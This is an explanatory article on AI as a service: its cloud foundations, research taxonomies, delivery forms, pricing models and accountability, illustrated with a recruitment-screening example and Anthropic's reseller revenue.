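# Artificial intelligence as a service: classifications, business models, delivery forms and accountability

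## What AI as a service is and who takes part in it

Artificial intelligence as a service (AIaaS) is AI supplied on demand over the internet, from computers that the customer neither owns nor maintains. A factory can send photographs from its production line to such a service and find out which parts are defective, without employing anyone who knows how to build an image classifier. A shop can add a chatbot to its website in much the same way. Many organisations could not use AI without renting it, because specialists are scarce and the hardware is expensive.

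Researchers in information systems use "AI as a service" broadly, for any cloud-based system through which people or organisations can build, train, run or manage AI models on demand. This includes finished applications, tools for programmers and plain computing power. Microsoft's explanation for its customers instead emphasises AI services and tools that a business can use without investing in the underlying infrastructure. Its list of types ranges from bots to data analytics but does not include rented processors. The broad definition is better for questions of responsibility, because the company that rents out the machines can also affect a result.

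### The cloud underneath

AIaaS takes its structure from cloud computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that takes little effort to obtain and give back. The definition includes five characteristics. Customers help themselves, without talking to anyone at the provider. They reach the service over a network from ordinary devices, share its machines with other customers, and can use more or less of it at short notice. The provider meters what they use.

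A customer cannot check all of these characteristics from outside. *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), a later NIST guide, examines who can confirm each one. Anybody can see whether a service is available over the internet, but only the provider knows how it shares its machines, or whether people are doing manual work behind an order form that looks automatic.

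The same guide separates three kinds of cloud service by what the customer gets and what the customer controls:

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) supplies processing, storage and networks. The customer chooses the operating system and installs whatever software it likes. An AI team that rents graphics processors and runs its own model on them is buying this.
- Platform as a service (PaaS) supplies an environment for building and running applications. The customer controls its own application, and perhaps some settings of the environment, but not the operating system or the servers.
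- Software as a service (SaaS) supplies a finished application, such as web-based email or recruitment software. The customer controls a few settings at most.

Under the NIST scheme, every cloud service falls into one of these three models, and Simmon complained that adding "as a service" to the name of every new product hides the difference. The complaint applies to AIaaS, since a buyer can tell from the label that the product includes AI and runs elsewhere, but not how much of it they control. Researchers therefore tend to sort AI services into layers that match the three cloud models.

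In cloud computing, a SaaS provider typically takes responsibility for keeping its application available, including any platform or infrastructure the application depends on. Keeping an application available is easier than making its output correct, and recruitment software that is always online can still misjudge applicants.

### Models, tokens and endpoints

Most of today's AI products depend on machine learning. In *training*, a developer runs a program over a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples well. Those numbers are the *weights*, and for practical purposes they are the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is *open-weight*. Many developers keep the weights private and sell only the use of the model.

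*Inference* means running the trained model to produce an output. It does not change the weights, so a model does not learn from a CV it processes unless someone trains it again.

Language models work on *tokens*, units of text that are often shorter than a word. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same input, such as a CV, can produce different answers. Providers of language models commonly bill by the token.

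A customer's program reaches the model through an *application programming interface* (API), a set of rules by which one program calls another. The *endpoint* is the network address that receives the calls. The program sends a *prompt*, which usually contains the material to process and instructions for processing it.

### One rejected applicant

An employer might buy recruitment software that sends each CV to a language model. One company trained the model, and another runs it on its own computers. Someone applies for a job, the software rates the application a poor match, and the employer turns the applicant down.

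Five parties take part. The *model developer* trained the model, and the *host* runs it on its computers. The *application maker* built the recruitment software on a model it gets from others. The *deployer* is the employer, which uses the finished product in its own work. The *affected person* is the applicant. A company can fill more than one of these roles. "Service provider" covers any company that sells AI as a service, so it can mean the developer, the host or the application maker.

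Some recruitment software runs on models supplied by other companies. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a skills-matching feature that uses Anthropic models running on Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosting models. An archived supplier list from HireVue, which sells interviewing and assessment software, also names Anthropic and Bedrock. ADP's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Notice* (2026) explains that the payroll and personnel company built its CV rating partly on an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers, so that software can measure how close two texts are in meaning. Outsiders cannot always find out which models a product uses. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, investigators examined two recruitment products in early 2026 and could not establish whether one of them, Talenteria, ran entirely on ChatGPT or partly on a model of its own.

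An application passes through the chain roughly as follows. The details come from several products, and any one product may work differently.

1. The employer writes a job description. The application maker's software sends it to the model on the host's machines, and the model returns a list of skills with a weight for each. PageUp lets the employer edit both before matching starts. The employer can therefore alter the results of people who have not yet applied.

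2. The applicant uploads a CV, and the application maker stores it for the employer. ADP keeps CV data for three years. The application maker's software extracts the text, and things can go wrong this early: a PDF of poor quality can leave an applicant with no rating at all.

3. The application maker's software puts the CV into a prompt. According to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, one such product first anonymises the CV and then instructs the model to act as a recruiter. The application maker writes these instructions. If it rewords them, the result may change although the CV and the model stay the same.

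4. The software sends the prompt to the host's endpoint. The host now has the text of the CV as well, and it runs the inference. It could change the result by running another version of the model or by refusing the request. The developer takes no part at this moment. On Bedrock it could not look in if it wanted to: AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a help page from Amazon's cloud company, states that developers have no access to the accounts in which their models run. But the developer fixed the weights beforehand, and they affect every answer.

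5. The output goes back to the application maker, whose own code turns it into a score and a label. PageUp uses five labels, from "Excellent Match" to "Not a Match".

6. A recruiter at the employer sees the label and decides. The employer has the CV, the rating and the last word. ADP sets no cut-off, so every application stays visible, and it presents the rating as one factor among many. Whether a busy recruiter opens the applications with low ratings is another matter.

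PageUp emphasises that the fourth and fifth steps are separate. Its language model only identifies skills, and a fixed formula then calculates the match in the same way for every candidate. This makes the arithmetic repeatable, but the result still depends on the model. In an invented example, a job calls for three skills with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the score is the weight of the matched skills divided by the total. An applicant with all three skills should get 10 out of 10. If the model misses the first skill because the CV describes it in unusual words, the formula gives 5 out of 10, and will do so every time the model misses that skill. If the employer had set the first weight at 1 instead of 5, the same miss would have given the applicant 5 out of 6. The score therefore combines the effects of the developer's training, the application maker's prompt and formula, and the employer's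 weights, and it doesn't show which of them caused an error.

It can be just as hard to tell who holds the data. PageUp tells its customers that Bedrock does not store or log prompts and outputs, but whether that is right depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the host keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and its staff may review them, though Anthropic does not receive them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the host keeps nothing. PageUp says only that it uses Anthropic models, so an applicant cannot tell which rule applies. If the application maker moves to a newer model, the host may start keeping CVs that it would previously have discarded, and the applicant may see no change.

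In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) treat AI services as supply chains connected by flows of data. In one of their examples, universities buy exam-proctoring software that contains Amazon's facial recognition. A company in such a chain may know little about others only a step or two away, a limit they call the accountability horizon.

### Responsible, accountable, liable

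People use these three words almost interchangeably, and in this example they need to come apart.

*Causal responsibility* is the factual question of whose conduct contributed to the result. In the rejected applicant's case, four companies may well have contributed. Cobbe and colleagues observe that typically no single actor controls the whole chain, and they argue that we must establish who was factually responsible for what before deciding who should answer for it.

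Many writers on AI have adopted a definition of *accountability* from public administration. Under the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), one party, the actor, must explain its conduct to another, the forum, and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only recommend a remedy still counts as a forum if someone else can act on the recommendation. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

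Openness alone is therefore not enough. PageUp pays an outside firm, Warden AI, for monthly bias audits and posts the results on a public dashboard. Those results could be useful to a regulator or a court, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to explain why a particular applicant was rated a poor match.

Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind. A company that sells software has no parliament overseeing it, but it does have customers. The employer can question the application maker and threaten to cancel. The application maker can try the same with the host, probably with less effect, since it needs the host more than the host needs it. This sort of accountability depends on contracts, so it isn't available to the applicant, who has bought nothing from any of these companies.

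*Legal liability* is an obligation under law to compensate someone, pay a penalty or put something right. It is one of the consequences a forum can impose, but it doesn't have to fall on whoever caused the problem. PageUp reminds its customers that in California an employer may not use an automated system that discriminates against applicants on protected grounds. An employer can break that rule with a model it didn't train and can't inspect. Liability also doesn't require an explanation, since a company can settle a claim without admitting anything or telling the applicant what went wrong.

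Contracts add another meaning of "responsible". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for the data they put into the service and the content they generate with it. This divides risk between the host and its customer, but it does not establish who caused an error or give the applicant anyone to question.

If the applicant complains, the recruiter can report the label and perhaps the list of matched skills. The application maker can produce its prompt and formula, but PageUp, for one, concedes that developers do not disclose their training data beyond what is in the published documentation. The host can confirm which model ran. The developer knows the model best but, on Bedrock, has never seen the CV. This leaves open who can explain the result, who can correct it, and who must pay.

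## How researchers classify AI services

The term "AI as a service" covers both the recruitment software an employer buys and the rented model it runs on, so researchers have looked for narrower categories. Most wanted to help customers choose a product or to study bias, not to settle who should be held responsible for a mistake. Their schemes help only partly with that question.

### Layers, from software to hardware

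Lins, Pandl and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, found researchers using a pile of overlapping names, such as "machine learning as a service", "inference as a service" and "analytics as a service". Most of these names referred to finished software. Cloud companies were by then also selling tools for AI developers and specialised hardware, which the literature had neglected. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with experts, Lins and colleagues divided AIaaS into three layers that match the cloud models SaaS, PaaS and IaaS:

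- AI software services are finished applications and ready-made building blocks, such as a chatbot or a service that recognises objects in photographs.
- AI developer services are tools for people who write AI software, including programming frameworks, code libraries and programs that tidy up data before training.
- AI infrastructure services supply computing power, storage and network capacity, including the specialised chips on which developers train and run models.

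The layers form a stack because a company can build its software on another company's developer tools, which may run on someone else's machines. A company doesn't have to build on another's tools, and a customer can buy any layer by itself.

The three layers are based more on cloud computing than on new evidence. An almost identical stack appears in the background section of *Drivers and Inhibitors for Organizations' Intention to Adopt Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the same research group (Pandl, Teigeler and colleagues). For that study, the group narrowed 1,600 publications to 30, added 14 by following citations, and interviewed eight practitioners. But the aim was to find out why organisations adopt AI services, and the group identified 12 factors that encourage adoption and 12 that discourage it. Borrowing from cloud computing is sensible, but Lins and colleagues do not test whether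 two people would put the same product in the same layer.

Some products would be hard to place because the software layer includes several kinds of product. With *inference as a service*, the customer sends data to a model that someone else has trained and gets a result back, but has little or no power to alter the model. With *machine learning as a service*, the customer trains its own model with the provider's help. The layer also includes finished applications. A factory whose programmers send photographs straight to an image classifier and an employer whose recruiters see only the words "Not a Match" are therefore both using services in the same layer.

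### What the customer controls

Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Context*, were interested in bias, and so in what a customer could do about it. They compiled a list of providers from earlier research, market reports, blogs and news articles, and compared the providers' websites and marketing materials. They deliberately followed the distinctions that providers themselves make. The result is three categories, in order of decreasing control for the customer:

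| | AutoML platforms | AI APIs | Fully managed AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Tools that build and deploy a custom model automatically | Ready-made models, paid for by use | Models and whole services that an outside company creates and runs |
| Typical problems | Classifying or predicting from tables of data | Recognising objects, translating, analysing text | Problems of one industry, such as screening candidates, predicting reoffending or allocating healthcare |
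| Customer's control | Training data and some training settings | Little or none over the model | Almost none; the customer works through the provider's own interface |
| Typical providers | Large cloud companies and specialised start-ups | Mostly large cloud companies | Specialised technology companies and start-ups |
| Expertise needed | Some knowledge of AI | Programming, but not necessarily AI | Very little |

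The customer of an automated machine learning (AutoML) platform mainly chooses which data to train on, what the model should predict, and how long training may take, and the platform does the rest.

All three of Lewicki and colleagues' categories fall largely within the software layer of Lins and colleagues' stack, so the two schemes complement each other to some extent. They also omit different things. Companies that rent out processors, for example, have their own layer in the stack but no category in Lewicki and colleagues' scheme.

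The table shows how much control the customer has. When the customer has almost none, the scheme assigns the rest to "the provider", but in recruitment software the provider may be several companies. This is the case with PageUp, which sells what Lewicki and colleagues would call a fully managed service. PageUp's customers can also edit the skills and weights, which gives them more control than the category suggests.

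Lewicki and colleagues call their taxonomy a first attempt and accept that its categories overlap. They exclude tools that customers download and run themselves. They also exclude large language models and generative AI, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, though they recognise that some of their points may apply there too. This exclusion was understandable when the paper came out in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, but it is now a large gap. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, as core AIaaS offerings.

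### Platforms, feature by feature

A third group, Geske, Hofmann and colleagues (2021), classified "AI service platforms" without choosing a single principle. In *Gateways to Artificial Intelligence*, they define these broadly as platforms through which two or more parties provide and exchange AI services. They used an established method for building taxonomies, alternating between examining real cases and consulting theory until another round no longer changed the taxonomy.

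They found 31 platforms through web searches and software review sites, and drafted the taxonomy from a random sample of 15. They revised it with the help of the literature and of 14 experts from organisations that used or offered such platforms. Two of the authors then classified all 31 separately, using the providers' websites, and discussed the results until they agreed. The taxonomy has 11 dimensions in three groups:

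- *Customer context* records whether the platform is made for particular industries, whether it is made for a particular activity such as logistics, and whether customers use it continuously or for single projects.
- *The platform's offering* records the type of AI service, any extra services, any extra resources such as ready-trained models, the pricing model, whether customers can write code, and what kind of graphical interface they get.
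- *Third-party integration* records which outside parties contribute to the platform, and whether they contribute resources, services or both.

The type of AI service is the dimension most directly related to control. On 13 platforms, customers could build and deploy models, and on three they could only deploy them. Nine sold ready-to-use services, where customers never work directly with the model, although it may keep learning from their data. Three combined ready-to-use services with tools for building. The remaining three sold other services, such as data labelling.

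Geske and colleagues derived three motives behind the platforms from the interviews and from the features that tended to occur together. The first is to let organisations create their own AI, which gives them much freedom but takes much work. The second is to offer finished AI that needs little work and allows little freedom. Most of the sample lay between these two extremes. The third motive is to supply something that helps with AI development, such as labelled data.

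The dimension for third parties looks promising for questions of responsibility, but it depends on what platforms disclose. The classification, which relied on public websites, found no third-party integration in 17 of the 31 platforms. It would have missed any supplier that a platform did not advertise. Recruitment software built on a rented model could be among the 17 if its maker never mentioned the model. Geske and colleagues left prices out of their counts because the websites so often omitted them.

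Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 39 providers, customers and consultants for a later paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*. They found that features like these depend on each other, so providers have to make trade-offs when they design a service, as do customers when they choose one.

Lins and colleagues had already described two such conflicts. A service that hides its workings is easier to use, but customers can't adjust the model or check whether the training data resemble their own. A provider that wants many customers has to train on generic data, which can make the model worse for some of them. They give the example of a model that predicts body weight from age, gender and height, which may do badly in Asia if it was trained on data from North America.

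These trade-offs matter for accountability because a customer that chooses a more convenient service may lose the means to find and correct errors. Lins and colleagues write that the customer hands control of the service, and responsibility for it, to the provider. This can only mean responsibility for running the service, since an employer using it still decides which applicants to reject.

### Companies instead of products

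Some later work classifies the companies. In *AI-as-a-Service Mediation*, van der Staay, Markic and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary businesses that turn another provider's basic AI service into a service of their own. They call these businesses mediators and describe them along 13 technical, organisational and service dimensions, with 56 characteristics in total. The maker of recruitment software is a mediator. The taxonomy is meant to show such companies their design choices.

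*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides the whole AI supply chain by role into infrastructure companies, data providers, model providers, and intermediaries that offer services such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or monitoring. Unlike the division into layers, this includes the suppliers of training data, who also influence the results. A division by role is better suited to accountability, but one company can have several roles, as the big infrastructure companies often supply intermediary services too.

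### Four current offerings

The schemes for products are older than much of what AI companies now sell. Four kinds of offering show how well they have lasted.

A *frontier model API* gives programs access to one of the most capable models, usually from the company that trained it. Cloud companies resell some of these models. A *hosted open-weight model* runs on the computers of a company such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, which need not have trained it. A *router* passes each request to one of several models or hosts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models from many providers through one API.

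An *agent* is a program that uses a model to plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as a search engine or a database. With a *managed agent*, the vendor also runs the program. *Governed By Agents* (2025) lists agent services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and from specialist vendors such as Salesforce.

Going by the definitions in each scheme, the four offerings fall roughly as follows:

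| | Lins and colleagues | Lewicki and colleagues | Geske and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model API | Software service (inference) | AI API in form, but out of scope | Ready-to-use service |
| Hosted open-weight model | Software service (inference) | AI API in form, but out of scope if it is a language model | Ready-to-use service, or deployment service if the customer supplies the weights |
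| Router | Software service to the customer, with no category for a reseller | AI API in form, but out of scope for language models | Ready-to-use service with third-party integration |
| Managed agent | Software or developer service, depending on how much the customer builds | Closest to a fully managed service, but out of scope if it runs on a language model | Ready-to-use or hybrid service |

The frontier API and the hosted open-weight model get nearly the same entries, although they divide control quite differently. A customer that buys a frontier model directly from its developer deals with one company that trained the model and runs it. With a hosted open-weight model, the developer has published the weights and the host runs a copy, possibly without any contact between them. If recruitment software built on such a model misjudges an applicant, the host may know little about the training,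 and the developer may not know that the host exists. Lins and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis that "other parties" may have trained the model.

The same model can also change category without behaving differently. Suppose an application maker stops buying access to an open-weight model and runs it on rented graphics processors instead. The model might give an applicant exactly the same score, but in the stack it has moved from a software service to an infrastructure service. Lewicki and colleagues would no longer count it as an AI service at all, since they exclude models that customers operate themselves.

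Routers fit best into the taxonomy of Geske and colleagues, which at least records that outside parties contribute. In the other two schemes, a router is hard to distinguish from a company that runs its own model. The two are also hard to distinguish by their network traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that an agent's requests go to the reseller's address whichever model they are meant for, and that most agents and developer toolkits let the user switch between routes by changing one setting. An application maker could therefore move from a developer's own API to a router in an afternoon, which would make any existing classification of its product out of date.

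Researchers have also developed new schemes for agents. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies eight agent platforms along six axes. One axis is whether the agent runs on the user's device, on a server the user manages, in the vendor's cloud, or inside the code of another application. The agent itself is a service only when it runs in the vendor's cloud, though an agent on a laptop may still call a rented model. Another axis is how the agent gets its tools, which can range from a fixed list to tools it discovers while working.

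*Agentic Metaverse Services* (2026) treats "agents as a service" as a separate paradigm. Older cloud services mostly connect to each other in fixed ways, whereas an agent can call other agents as needed. If so, the companies involved may differ from task to task, and a category assigned to the product at purchase cannot reflect that.

Language models are also hard to place on a single scale of control. A customer of a frontier API has no control over the training data and usually little over the weights, which would put it low on the scale, but it can greatly change what the model does by rewriting the prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's request. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the model shows bias against some group, an organisation may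 be unable to tell whether the cause is its own prompt, someone else's, or the two in combination.

### Five questions about control

For accountability, it is more useful to ask who can do what in a particular arrangement. Five questions cover most of this: who holds the weights, who runs inference, who can change the model, who sees the data, and who decides what the model is used for.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it again after a complaint and test it on similar cases. If the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer and any host with a copy can do this. If the weights are public, a regulator or an expert working for a rejected applicant can do it too, though they would still need to know that the host had used the same weights.

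The company that runs inference can best confirm which model produced a given answer, so it is important to know which company that is. An application maker that buys through a router may not know who runs inference.

Several parties may be able to change the model or its behaviour. The developer can release a new version. The host can compress the model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. The application maker can rewrite the prompt. Such changes make AI systems harder to check from outside. Brecker and co-authors, who interviewed AI experts about certification and similar assessments, found that these methods work poorly for systems that change. A useful classification would record who can make a change without telling the others.

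Who sees the data affects privacy, so an applicant has reason to care how many companies receive their CV. It also limits who can explain a result, since the developer may never have seen the CV. Each router or outside tool adds another company that may see the data.

The remaining question is who chooses the use, which can involve more parties than the customer. An employer decides to screen applicants with software, but the application maker had already designed it for that purpose, and the developer or host may have been able to forbid that use, though they may not know it is happening. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) points out that providers have fewer opportunities to oversee customers or intervene when customers can start using a service without dealing with them directly. A general-purpose model makes oversight even harder, since the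 same endpoint may be summarising minutes for one customer and rating job applicants for another.

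## What is sold: delivery forms and ways of charging

The maker of a recruitment product can often get the same model by several routes. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's Claude models are available through Anthropic's own API and through three cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The model might rate a CV the same way on each, but the route determines whose contract the maker signs, who sends the bill and whose computers process the CV.

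The table gives the usual arrangement for each delivery form. For contrast, it also includes a model run on the customer's own machines, which isn't a service.

| Delivery form | Customer's contract | Who sends the bill | Who operates the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | With the developer | Developer | Developer, often on rented computers | Claude through Anthropic's API |
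| Cloud marketplace | With the cloud company, the developer or both | Cloud company | Usually the cloud company | GPT-6.1 on Amazon Bedrock |
| Host of open-weight models | With the host | Host | Host | A DeepSeek model on Together AI |
| Router | With the router | Router | Whichever host or developer the router picks | OpenRouter |
| AI built into business software | With the software company | Software company | Often a supplier the customer never deals with | Claude in Salesforce's products |
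| Managed agent | With the vendor of the agent service | The same vendor | The vendor or its supplier; the vendor also runs the agent program | Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI |
| Customer's own machines | Only a licence for the weights | Nobody, for the model itself | Customer | A DeepSeek model downloaded from Hugging Face |

### Direct from the developer, or through a cloud

The simplest arrangement is to buy access directly from the model's developer. Anthropic's API customers pay for the tokens they use, with no minimum commitment, and choose among models ranging from the fast, cheap Haiku to the more capable Opus, as InterCapital explains to investors. The same company trained and operates the model, so customers know where to take a complaint.

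Even so, the developer may not own the computers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places cloud companies between chip makers and model developers because they supply the capacity for both training and inference. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). A customer of the direct API has no contract with Amazon and may not know whether Amazon's machines are processing its data.

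In a cloud marketplace, the cloud company also acts as a seller. An AWS executive told Haranas (2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*) that Bedrock offers over a hundred models. Model developers are attracted by the cloud company's sales force and existing customers, and customers presumably like having one fewer supplier to approve and pay.

The seller can be hard to identify. *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, describes in detail a confidential draft prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which journalists saw in September 2026. Anthropic told investors that it contracts directly with customers who buy through cloud marketplaces, although the cloud companies collect the payments. It counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, on the grounds that it sets the price and delivers the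 service. OpenAI reportedly complained to its investors and staff that this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was the "principal" in the sale and was following established accounting rules.

Model developers can't look into the Bedrock accounts where their models run, so Anthropic is the principal, in accounting terms, for a service it can't observe. Revenue accounting rules don't determine who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. An application maker on Bedrock may have a contract with Anthropic, a bill from Amazon and a model running on Amazon's computers, so each company can plausibly say the other is responsible.

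The cloud company may also move the data. Canadian organisations can call GPT-6.1 on Bedrock from two Canadian regions, but AWS sends the requests on to supported locations in North America, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026). Customers can limit where requests go. An applicant in Calgary whose CV passes through such a system cannot, and would need to know the employer's settings to find out where the CV went.

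### Hosts, routers and finished products

Companies that host open-weight models usually run them on rented graphics processors and charge by the token or by the second. The model's developer has no part in the sale beyond the licence it attached to the weights.

A customer who uses a router has one contract and one bill, but may be using dozens of companies. The router passes the CV to a host or developer that the customer may not have chosen. This is convenient when one host is down or too expensive, but it means that the seller the customer knows best has no model to inspect.

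Buyers of business software are even further from the model's developer. Companies that use Salesforce's AI features depend on Anthropic if those features run on Claude, but they buy from and complain to Salesforce, and only Salesforce can take the complaint to Anthropic. Rework, a site for business managers, tells these companies that they are Anthropic customers whether or not they think of themselves that way, but legally they are Salesforce's customers.

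The vendor of a managed agent also runs the agent program, so it holds the record of the whole task, not only the individual prompts. OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December that Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI was in public preview, describing it as a way to build agents that keep their context through longer tasks. Such an agent might read a CV, look up the applicant's former employers and draft a rejection. If it looked up the wrong company, the vendor's logs could be the only evidence of the mistake. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that uses it.

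An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of this. Nobody else sees the CVs, changes the model or switches it off, and the organisation can keep the exact weights for as long as a complaint might arise. But it has to buy the hardware and employ people to maintain it. It also has no supplier to question. If the model turns out to be biased, the developer owes the organisation very little, because it published the model for anyone to use.

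### Four ways of charging

Charging by the token usually means separate prices for input and output. Suppose an application maker has 10,000 CVs to rate. Each takes 3,000 input tokens, including the job description and the instructions, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply. At invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the bill is:

- Input: 10,000 × 3,000 = 30 million tokens, which cost $90.
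- Output: 10,000 × 500 = 5 million tokens, which cost $75.
- Total: $165, or 1.65 cents per CV.

Output is a seventh of the tokens but nearly half of the cost. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens per CV instead of 500, the bill would rise to $240, whether or not the ratings improved. Sellers who charge by the token therefore earn more from wordy models, while customers save money by keeping inputs and outputs short. Shortening them is usually harmless, but not always. An application maker could save $30 by cutting 1,000 tokens from each input, which would hurt applicants whose best experience is on the last page of the CV.

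With a *subscription*, the customer pays a fixed fee for a period, typically per user and with some limit on use. Each extra answer costs the seller money, so the seller earns most from customers who use the product least. It therefore has a reason to shorten answers, tighten limits or switch to a cheaper model. According to 金融界, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage charges and $789 million from subscriptions. Anthropic expects usage charges to remain the great majority of its revenue.

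A customer that buys *reserved capacity* pays for a fixed amount of computing power whether it uses it or not. At a hypothetical $240 a day, this would be cheaper than paying by the token if the application maker rated more than about 14,500 CVs a day. The seller gets a predictable income and earns nothing extra for long answers. Each additional CV costs the customer nothing until the capacity is full, so the customer has a reason to use all of it. An employer that once screened only the applications for popular jobs might start screening applications for every job.

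Anthropic is also a buyer, and Franzen points out that its infrastructure contracts can oblige it to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use, while many of its own customers have made no long-term commitment. A single equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Some sellers charge by *completed result*, such as a resolved customer query or a rated CV. At an invented price of 4 cents per rating, the 10,000 CVs would bring in $400, leaving an application maker that paid $165 for the model with $235 for its other costs and profit. The customer no longer pays for waste, but the application maker's incentives depend on what the contract counts as a result. If every rating counts, it earns as much from a careless "Not a Match" as from a careful one, while counting only successful hires gives it a reason to recommend more people.

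The way of charging also affects how much a seller gains by secretly using a cheaper model than the customer expects. A reseller that charges $165 for the named model but uses one at a fifth of the price pays $33 and keeps $132. In 2025, the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude through their marketplaces, or about $26 on a $165 order, so cheating would bring in about five times as much as that commission. This calculation shows that resellers have a motive to cheat, but only tests of live services can show whether they do.

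A seller that charges by subscription or per result may be able to switch to a cheaper model without deceiving anyone. An application maker that promised "AI screening" without naming a model can make the switch and keep the savings. The effect on the applicants being screened could be the same as if the switch had been deceptive.

### Seven kinds of seller

*From Ideas to Actions* (Qu, 2026) examines which of these businesses make money. Written mainly to guide start-up founders, it covers 29 sellers of inference as of June 2026. Qu used public sources to profile each seller, including its revenue model, customers and costs, and then sorted the sellers into seven archetypes. The term "nearly profitable" covers companies that had disclosed a path to profit or seemed likely to earn more from each sale than it cost them.

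| Archetype | Examples | Sellers | Profitable | Nearly profitable | Losing money or subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cloud companies that sell inference alongside other services | Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners of frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chip makers with their own inference cloud | Cerebras, Groq | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Companies that rent out processors or run data platforms for businesses | Lambda, Databricks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
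| Hosts of open-weight models on rented processors | Together AI, Fireworks AI | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Distributors | OpenRouter, Hugging Face | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sellers in the Chinese market | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Eight of the 29 were profitable, and none of them was an independent company whose main business was inference. Distributors did comparatively well because they don't pay for the computing themselves. But their combined annual revenue was estimated at less than $300 million, and the big cloud companies could undercut them by routing requests for free.

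Qu chose the sample deliberately, so the shares don't describe the whole market, and flagged 22 of the 30 company profiles (one of them outside the sample) as having limited data. The figure for cloud companies is especially generous because it can reflect the profits of Amazon or Microsoft as a whole, so Bedrock might lose money and still count as profitable. The archetypes also mix business models with geography, because a Chinese company that owns a frontier model goes in the Chinese group.

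Qu's entry describing Anthropic as burning cash is already dated. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. This was the only profitable quarter that Anthropic disclosed, and the company still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year.

The finding about hosts matters most for accountability. Five of the six were losing money, in a market where technical advantages spread quickly and distributors use competing sellers to push prices down. Such a host has a strong incentive to make inference cheaper, perhaps by compressing the model, and customers may not notice. It might also go out of business. Qu mentions that some of the sellers had major changes in operating status since June. If a host closed, there could be no other company able to confirm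 which model had processed a rejected applicant's CV.

### Anthropic's dependence on its resellers

In October 2026 the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public document that US law requires before a stock-market listing. Together with the earlier draft, it gives an unusually clear view of how much of a developer's revenue passes through other companies. The share that came through cloud marketplaces grew as follows:

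| Period | Share of revenue through cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |

The marketplace share of revenue has levelled off, but total revenue is still growing. It reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure a year earlier, so marketplace sales came to roughly $7.8 billion. The cloud companies also collect a growing share of the payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and its cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year before.

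Investors have to allow for this when they compare developers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cautions that Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with the revenue that most listed software companies report.

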